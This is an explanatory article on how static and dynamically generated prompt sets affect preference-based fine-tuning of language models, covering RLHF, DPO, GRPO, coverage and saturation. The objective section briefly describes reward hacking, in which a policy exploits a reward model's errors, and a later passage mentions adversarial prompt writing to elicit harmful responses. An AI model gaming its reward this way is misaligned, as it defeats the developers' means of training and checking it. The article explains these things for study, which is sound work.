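# Static and dynamically generated prompt sets in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

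## What are training prompts, and what makes a set of them static or dynamic?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers turn it into an assistant with further methods, together called post-training. The online RLHF Book lists three: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT.

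All of these methods need prompts. A prompt is everything the model receives before it responds. It includes the user's request and, where they exist, a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, tool definitions and the earlier turns of the conversation. Developers usually gather their training prompts before a run begins and draw on the same collection until it ends. Such a collection is a static prompt set if the sampling also doesn't depend on the model's progress. In a dynamic prompt set, the contents or the sampling weights change during training because a person or an automated process reselects, collects or writes prompts.

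### The training pipeline

Most later work starts from the recipe used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In the first, supervised step, the contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

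Next came the comparisons. For each of a further set of prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

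$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. This means we can't tell from the comparisons whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another.

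In the last step, the supervised model becomes the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It receives a randomly chosen stored prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes responses that score above expectation more likely and the others less likely. A second network estimates the expected score, and PPO clips each update so that one batch cannot change the policy much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later variant, does not use the second network. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If all the responses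 score the same, every difference from the average is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty term.

### The objective, symbol by symbol

Behind PPO and its relatives stands one objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

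- $D$ is the distribution of prompts. In practice it is a stored list together with a rule for drawing from it, and $x \sim D$ means that the prompt $x$ comes from that draw.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The response $y$ comes from the policy itself.
- $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average reward over prompts and responses.
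- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the supervised model before any reinforcement learning.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ sets the price of parting.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Its scores are most reliable for responses like those in the comparison data. A policy that produces very different responses can score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

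Over a run, the responses $y$ in the formula change as $\theta$ changes, because the policy generates them. The prompts $x$ are always sampled from $D$, which the optimisation does not change.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ (a formula without $D$ in it, although that holds only for a policy free to treat every prompt separately). One can solve this for $r$. The reward then equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences within a prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from comparisons, with $y_w$ for the preferred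 response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training with this loss, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The original form of DPO does not require sampling from the policy during training.

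That convenience makes DPO depend heavily on the stored responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a toy example in which DPO admits solutions that RLHF rules out, and advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. A wide range of prompts does not guarantee good coverage of responses, since a dataset can include every topic that users raise and still pair each prompt with two responses unlike anything the current policy would write.

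### Three places where prompts enter

Initial supervised training, reward model comparisons and policy training all use prompts, and the three sets can differ. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised training, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for policy training. Contractors wrote some of the prompts in the first two sets. The policy-training prompts all came from customers of OpenAI's API.

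Those customers had been trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT. For the first version, the researchers had to ask contractors for prompts because users rarely sent plain instructions to ordinary GPT-3. People write prompts to suit the model they are using, so even a prompt set collected from real use depends on which model was available at the time.

The prompts used to collect comparisons for the reward model can differ from the policy's training prompts much more than they did in InstructGPT. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored it with a ready-made reward model from another group. Researchers who do this have no control over the prompts used to train the reward model. In standard DPO, by contrast, the comparison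 prompts are also the policy's training prompts.

### Old prompts, new responses

Papers on this subject often distinguish "online" from "offline" training. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* that these terms usually describe only where the responses come from. In online training the current policy writes them (they are on-policy responses), while in offline training people or an earlier version of the model wrote them beforehand. Whether the prompts change is a separate choice, and all four combinations of online or offline training with static or changing prompts exist. Two of the examples below are versions of eva, Ye and colleagues' method, in which a model rewrites training prompts.

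| | An earlier model wrote the responses | The current policy writes the responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Static prompts** | Offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues: the starting model answers 1,000 prompts once, before training | Online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues: the policy answers the same 1,000 prompts afresh as training goes on |
| **Dynamic prompts** | Offline eva in Ye and colleagues: new prompts after each full round, with answers from the previous checkpoint | Online eva in Ye and colleagues: new prompts from batch to batch, with answers from the current policy |

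Much "online" work belongs in the top right cell. In online AI feedback, for instance, a language model compares two fresh responses at every step, but the prompts still come from a dataset. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the objective, with this dataset written as $D$.

Only the age of the responses differs between the cells in the table's top row, so comparing them also isolates the effect of age. The comparison uses a win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a baseline model. At 50% the two models are level. The judge may be a person or another language model. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples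 in its prompt. Judges also tend to favour long answers. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this by estimating how often the judge would prefer the model's responses if they were as long as the baseline's.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 as judge. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.3%, compared with 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Training ran for 1,500 steps and went through all the prompts every 32 steps, so it used each prompt about 47 times. When the researchers updated the response-writing copy of the model only every ten steps, so that the responses were slightly out of date, the win rate still reached 81.6%.

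These results are for one model with 8 billion parameters, and part of the gain may be an artefact, because the reward model favoured longer responses, responses grew longer during online training, and length control may not fully offset this. The gap was much smaller in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and to 58.7% with online training. Still, the 30-point difference arose without any change in the prompts, so an experiment that compares an offline method on static prompts with an online method on changing prompts cannot show how much the prompts contributed.

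### Three ways in which a prompt set can fall short

Fresh responses do not cure every weakness of a static set. Three weaknesses need separate names, because they have different causes.

A prompt is saturated when the policy's responses to it score so alike that it gives almost no training signal. This can happen because the prompt has become too easy or is still too hard. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped every problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which removed roughly half of each batch.

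A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in use but is absent or rare among the training prompts. To find one, a developer has to compare the training set with the deployment distribution, which is the range and frequency of prompts the model receives in use. For example, more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, which left a gap wherever customers wrote in other languages. The trained model still sometimes followed instructions in those languages, so a gap does not always lead to failure.

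History mismatch is the difference between the earlier assistant turns stored in a dataset and those the current policy would have produced. It arises because a prompt includes the conversation so far, and in a stored conversation another model, or an older version of this one, wrote the assistant's turns. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) explains that a policy trained on fixed logs never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes, which build on each other in a real conversation. Sampling a new final response does not fix this, since the earlier turns stay the same.

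### Four kinds of dynamic prompt set

The simplest way to make a prompt set dynamic is to **reselect from a pool**. The pool stays the same, but the training program chooses which prompts to use during training. Wang and colleagues describe how the developers of the open model Olmo 3 drop prompts whose responses all receive the same reward and sample others until the batch is full again. Reselection directly addresses saturation, but it cannot close a coverage gap if the pool lacks the relevant situation. A schedule that developers set in advance, such as mathematics first and code afterwards, still counts as static here because the policy's progress does not affect it.

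Developers can also **collect prompts from use**. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human feedback from deployed models. New conversations provide new prompts, and collecting them repeatedly makes the set dynamic. InstructGPT's prompts also came from customers, but Ouyang and colleagues collected them before policy training and added none during it, so the set was static for that run.

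In the third kind, **a model rewrites or generates the prompts**. Eva, for instance, selects prompts on which the policy's responses differ widely in score and generates variations of those prompts. This needs no new users, but the new prompts may not resemble anything users would ask.

The fourth kind comes from **an adversary**, a person or model that looks for prompts on which the policy behaves badly. Anthropic's contractors wrote such prompts by hand to try to draw harmful responses out of its models, and researchers have since trained models to do the same work. Ye and colleagues criticize one such method because an attacker whose only goal is to make the policy fail may settle on prompts that the policy cannot learn from. Their own prompt writer looks for prompts on which the policy's best response is much better than its average or worst one, because this gap shows that the policy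 can already produce a better response.

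## In theory, when does the choice of prompts change what the model learns?

The RLHF objective is an average over the prompt distribution $D$. Under ideal conditions, its solution depends on which prompts $D$ contains but not on their frequencies. Real language models never meet these conditions, but the ideal case is a useful starting point because every other way in which prompts matter comes from the failure of a particular condition.

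### The best policy for a single prompt

Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution one prompt at a time. For a prompt $x$, the policy earns

$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and the full objective is the average of $J_x$ over $D$. Now write out in full the formula from which DPO starts:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

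where $Z(x)$ simply makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and putting the result into $J_x$ gives

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a shortfall that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this prompt. The full objective weights each prompt's shortfall by $D(x)$. A policy that can treat every prompt separately brings all the shortfalls to zero at once, and then the weights make no difference. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy chooses the better response 88% of the time, whether the prompt makes up 1% or 99% of the training set.

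A prompt with $D(x) = 0$ drops out of the average, so the objective has the same value however the model responds to it. In the ideal case, therefore, only the support of $D$ (the set of prompts with probability above zero) matters.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a policy that works like a table, with a separate entry for every pair of prompt and response. No language model works this way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token prompts, which is already more than the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) add in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that common training practices such as early stopping also restrict the policy, so the algebra behind DPO no longer strictly holds.

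### When prompts share parameters

A toy model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows what sharing does. It serves two types of prompt. Type A is best served by $\theta = 1$, with loss $(\theta - 1)^2$, and type B by $\theta = 0$, with loss $\theta^2$. If a share $p$ of the training prompts is of type A, the average loss is

$$p(\theta - 1)^2 + (1-p)\,\theta^2$$

which is smallest at $\theta = p$. Training on 90% A therefore gives $\theta = 0.9$, with a loss of 0.01 on A, 0.81 on B and 0.09 on average.

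If use of the model shifts to half A and half B, the mean loss at $\theta = 0.9$ becomes 0.41, while a model trained on an even mix would have $\theta = 0.5$ and a mean loss of 0.25. In general, if the share of A in use is $q$, the mean loss is $(p - q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term, here 0.16, is the loss from training on the wrong mix. The second term is the loss from using one parameter for both types, and no choice of prompts removes it. With a separate parameter for each type, both terms would be zero for any training mix that included some of each.

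In the example, A and B conflict by construction. If $\theta = 1$ were best for both types, training on A alone would also solve B. This is how a model can follow instructions in languages that barely appear in its training prompts. Only experiments can show whether two kinds of prompt help or hinder each other in a real network.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves a related result for DPO. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward function, and a policy with limited parameters can express only some reward functions. If the true reward function is not among them, DPO fits the closest one it can express, where closeness is weighted by the number of comparisons the data contains for each prompt and pair of responses. The learned policy therefore depends on those counts even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true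 rewards.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy again has a single parameter and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$. Nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 1 and 0. To fit them, DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the response with reward 1 more likely and the best response less likely. With $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ ends near 0.5 and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.88. Maximising the RLHF objective directly would have lowered $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues vary the mix of response pairs here, but the counts in their theorem cover prompts as well as response pairs, so an uneven mix of prompts can have the same effect.

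Prompts can also interfere with each other without sharing parameters. Hu and colleagues consider a reference model that already matches human preferences on some prompts and is far off on others. DPO uses one value of $\beta$ for all of them, and the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ even where they were already right. If people prefer one of two responses 70% of the time and the reference model already gives it 70% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises that to 84%. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO and several of its relatives cannot improve the model on prompts where it is far off without moving it away from the human proportions on prompts where it already matches them. This is harmful only if the aim is to match those proportions, and it is an improvement if the developer wants the model to give the more popular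 answer every time.

### When samples run out

Frequencies also matter because training sets are finite, so a kind of request can be in the support of the distribution but missing from the data. Suppose that developers draw 31,000 prompts at random from real use, about as many as InstructGPT used for policy training. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 prompts has about a 4.5% chance of being missing from the set. For one that makes up one in 100,000, the chance is 73%.

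Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turn this into a theorem about collecting comparisons. A learner draws $T$ prompts uniformly at random from a pool of $N$ and asks a labeller to compare two responses to each. It fits a reward function to the labels, then picks the response with the highest estimated reward for every prompt in the pool. Das and colleagues judge it by its suboptimality gap,

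$$R(T) = \max_x \Big[\max_y r(x,y) - r\big(x, \pi_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

which is the reward lost on the prompt where the learner does worst. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that $T$ is much smaller than $N$. The theorem states that for some pools the gap is, with high probability, at least a constant.

The proof constructs such a pool. Every prompt has two responses. Let $z$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $w$ be the reward weights, so that the difference in reward is $z \cdot w$. All prompts but one have $z = (1, 0)$, and the remaining prompt has $z = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which makes the first response better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

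A learner that never draws the odd prompt sees only comparisons that depend on the first weight. If every label favours the first response, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights predict the right response on every ordinary prompt, but on the odd prompt they predict a difference of $-\alpha/2$, so the learner picks the wrong response and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of prompts, and show that all of this happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$ after $T$ comparisons. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, the probability is at least 98% and the loss on the odd prompt is 9.2 points of reward.

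Shared parameters cause part of the error here too. A learner with a separate estimate for each prompt would have had to guess on the odd prompt, and would have been right half the time. A learner with shared weights instead applies a pattern from the ordinary prompts, which happens to be wrong for the odd one.

The theorem shows that random sampling can miss a rare prompt on which the learner then fails badly. The gap is for the single worst prompt, and averaged over the pool the loss in this example is less than 0.001. One correct label on the odd prompt would have repaired the estimate, and a learner allowed more labels than there are prompts in the pool could label every prompt. Das and colleagues' remedy is to collect each comparison where the reward estimate is least certain, which gives a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The theorem applies to choosing prompts for labelling,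 not to choosing prompts for updating a policy. Ye and colleagues cite it to support their finding that rewriting uniformly chosen prompts works less well than rewriting selected ones, but they measured average win rates on benchmarks, which the theorem does not cover.

### Coverage of responses and coverage of prompts

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a ratio to measure how well the stored responses cover those that a trained policy might give. Their global coverage condition requires a finite constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

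$$\max_{x,y\,:\,D(x)>0} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

The reference model is in the denominator because it is assumed to have generated the responses in the comparison data. The condition is very hard to satisfy because "every possible policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least one divided by the reference probability of that response. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, this lower bound is about $10^{30}$.

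Their local coverage condition requires the same bound only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model stays below a limit $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The resulting constant, $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the global condition, while the local one is enough for RLHF with fresh responses. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and RLHF's is at most proportional to $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The RLHF result also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, because the bound and the KL penalty together keep the policy near the reference.

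The proof that DPO can fail uses three responses, only two of which the reference model can produce. A policy can fit the comparisons between those two almost perfectly while giving each slightly too little probability and the remainder to the third response, which appears in no comparison. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL penalty is infinite. RLHF samples from its own policy, so the third response would turn up in its samples and the penalty would apply during training. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. A drawback of the local condition, which Song and colleagues note, is that its constant can grow exponentially with the KL limit.

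All of these ratios concern responses to prompts that already occur in $D$, so a dataset could satisfy the global condition and still lack a whole category of user request. The corresponding ratio for prompts is $P(x)/D(x)$, where $P$ is the deployment distribution. If this ratio never exceeds $B$ and losses are never negative, the mean loss in deployment is at most $B$ times the mean loss in training. In the toy model, type B prompts go from 10% of training to 50% of deployment, so $B$ is 5 and the bound is $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$, close to the actual loss of 0.41. If a deployment prompt is absent from training, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the same ratio. In their general result, the error from having only $n$ samples scales as $B/\sqrt{n}$, so a ratio five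 times as large requires 25 times as much data for the same guarantee.

### A better policy does not change the next prompt

In single-turn training, nothing makes the gap between $P$ and $D$ widen as the policy improves, because such training is what reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit. In each round, a context is drawn from a fixed distribution, the policy takes one action and receives a reward, and the round ends. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Song and colleagues argue that a response of many tokens can be treated as one action because nothing unpredictable happens while the model writes it, since each new token is added to the text before it.

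In a contextual bandit, the next prompt is drawn from $D$ regardless of what the policy has just written. If the prompts matched real use at the start of training, they still match at the end, provided that use hasn't changed. In chess, by contrast, a program's moves affect which positions it reaches later, so a stronger program reaches positions that a weaker one never reached.

A stronger policy does not by itself create a mismatch between the prompts and real use, so anyone who argues that a model has outgrown its prompts needs to explain how. One possibility is saturation, where the prompts no longer help the model improve but are still as representative of real use as before.

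In conversations, the choice of prompts can also matter because of history mismatch. The prompt for the second turn is $x_2 = (x_1, y_1, u_2)$, where $x_1$ is the first prompt, $y_1$ is the policy's response, and $u_2$ is the user's reply. Changing the policy therefore changes the distribution of $x_2$, so the bandit argument no longer applies.

People may also change how they use a model, bringing it harder or different requests once they find that it can handle them, as OpenAI's customers did with InstructGPT. This happens outside the training loop, and no reward or loss computed on $D$ would reveal it.

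### Choosing a policy when future use is unknown

If developers can't predict how people will use a model, they need some rule for choosing among policies without a known $P$. Let $V(\pi, x)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ on prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of deployment distributions that they consider possible. Three candidate rules are

$$\text{average reward:} \quad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[V(\pi,x)]$$

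$$\text{worst-case reward:} \quad \max_\pi\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[V(\pi,x)]$$

$$\text{minimax regret:} \quad \min_\pi\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \Big(\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[V(\pi',x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[V(\pi,x)]\Big)$$

Ordinary RLHF follows the average rule, which in effect assumes that the prompts the model meets in use will resemble $D$. The worst-case rule maximizes reward on whichever distribution gives the policy the lowest reward. Regret, the quantity in large brackets, is the reward that the best available policy would have earned on $P$ minus the reward that this policy earns. Minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible. A policy that could treat every prompt separately would satisfy all three rules by using $\pi^*$ everywhere, so the choice of rule matters only because real models share parameters across prompts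 and have limited data.

The worst-case rule has a weakness when some prompts have no good answer. Suppose type B in the toy model consists of requests that no response can satisfy, such as a request for next week's lottery numbers. Whatever the model does, its loss is at least 1 on these prompts, so the loss on B becomes $\theta^2 + 1$. The loss on A is still $(\theta - 1)^2$, and the prompts in deployment may be any mix of A and B.

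| Rule | Chosen $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, training on 90% A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Without the extra loss of 1, the worst-case rule would also have chosen 0.5. With it, B is always the worse of the two types, so the rule sets the only parameter to suit B and ignores A entirely. Minimax regret ignores the extra loss because even the best policy would have incurred it. If $\theta$ had no effect on B, so that the loss there was always 1, the worst-case rule would rank all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 2 equally and would not favor learning A. An adversary that trains a policy by searching for its lowest rewards has the same problem.

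Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which noise has this effect. The task is to estimate an average under squared error, and the only answers available are 0.3 and 0.6. The data come either from a source that always returns 0.1 or from a fair coin that returns 0 or 1, which adds an unavoidable error of 0.25 to any answer. On the coin, 0.6 has an error of 0.26 and 0.3 has an error of 0.29. On the constant source, the errors are 0.25 and 0.04. The worst-case rule picks 0.6 because both answers have their largest error on the coin, where 0.6 is slightly better. Its largest regret is 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3, which has a largest regret of 0.03.

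They also give an example that favours the worst-case rule. One model loses 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, while a rival loses slightly more than 0.5 on the first but only 0.4 on the second. Most people would choose the rival. Minimax regret rejects it because a specialist model that is useless on the second distribution has zero loss on the first. The first distribution therefore decides the comparison of regret, and the rival does slightly worse there. Regret thus depends on which policies count as available, and for a language model nobody knows the best attainable reward on a prompt. Ye and colleagues adopt minimax regret for eva because they treat the future distribution of prompts as unknown, but they have to estimate regret from sampled responses.

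Work on robust fine-tuning has mostly used the worst-case rule. Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, built worst-case versions of RLHF and DPO for prompts that differ from those in training. When they trained on one collection of preferences and tested on two others, reward models became more accurate on average, with marked gains on some tasks, such as reasoning. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) proposes another such method and criticises earlier ones as often too conservative, which may make it hard to gain robustness on unfamiliar tasks without losing performance on familiar ones. The toy model shows an extreme form of this trade-off.

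Agarwal and Zhang require every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ to be a reweighting of the training distribution. Reweighting can make a rare prompt common, but an absent prompt still has probability zero. In their framework, switching from average reward to either of the other rules therefore cannot add missing prompts, which have to come from another source.

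## Why do the same prompts teach less as the model improves, and does reselecting them help?

A prompt saturates once nearly all the policy's responses to it score the same. Developers who reselect prompts from a fixed pool try to train on those that still get both good and bad responses.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$. The variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. In a toy policy with a single parameter $\theta$ and $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the slope of the average reward, $dp/d\theta$, is also $p(1-p)$. It falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the average gradient step on that prompt moves the parameter about 25 times less.

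In practice nobody knows $p$, and training has to work from samples. GRPO usually divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $G$ responses, this gives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

which weights response $i$ in the update. If seven of eight responses succeed, each success gets 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so the division partly makes up for failures being rare. It cannot help when all eight agree, because every numerator is zero. That happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

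| Success rate $p$ | Reward variance | All 8 responses agree | All 16 responses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% |

The figures are the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore becomes more useful as the policy improves, and becomes less useful only after the success rate passes 50%.

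*DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on mathematics, reports that the number of problems with only correct responses kept rising during training. In early runs, scores also became uniform because the policy grew less random and gave nearly identical responses to some problems. Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, restored some variety without changing the prompts.

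### Learned rewards and human comparisons

Human comparisons also become less informative as responses become more similar. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the better of two responses 88% of the time if their rewards differ by 2, and 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. For someone who starts with no idea which response is better, a label provides about 0.47 bit of information when the difference is 2 and 0.007 bit when it is 0.2, where one bit would identify the better response with certainty. It would take at least 65 labels of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

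A reward model returns real numbers, so two responses almost never get exactly the same score, and GRPO's update is almost never exactly zero, even on a saturated prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so two responses that score 3.00 and 3.02 get advantages of −1 and 1, just as they would if they scored 1 and 5. The 0.02 difference may be only error in the reward model, in which case the update can push the policy in an arbitrary direction.

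### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general limit on what a policy can learn from a prompt. If $V(x;\theta)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

The left-hand side is the size of the gradient, $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation of the reward falls by a factor of eight, the bound falls by a factor of four. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient is zero for a policy that fails in the same way every time, just as it is for one that always succeeds.

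Razin and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and its change in reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised training.

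One alternative explanation is that sampling rarely turned up a good response. To test this, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed, within a reasonable time, on inputs where the starting model had spread its probability over equally wrong labels. Supervised training solved the same inputs quickly.

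Higher learning rates did not help, because they enlarge every prompt's contribution alike, but a short round of supervised training did. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. With good answers for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward on the training prompts that it reached after a full supervised round. Example answers can therefore help the model learn from prompts that are saturated because they are too hard, if somebody can write those answers. None of the rewards in these experiments came from human feedback.

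*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to RLHF. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

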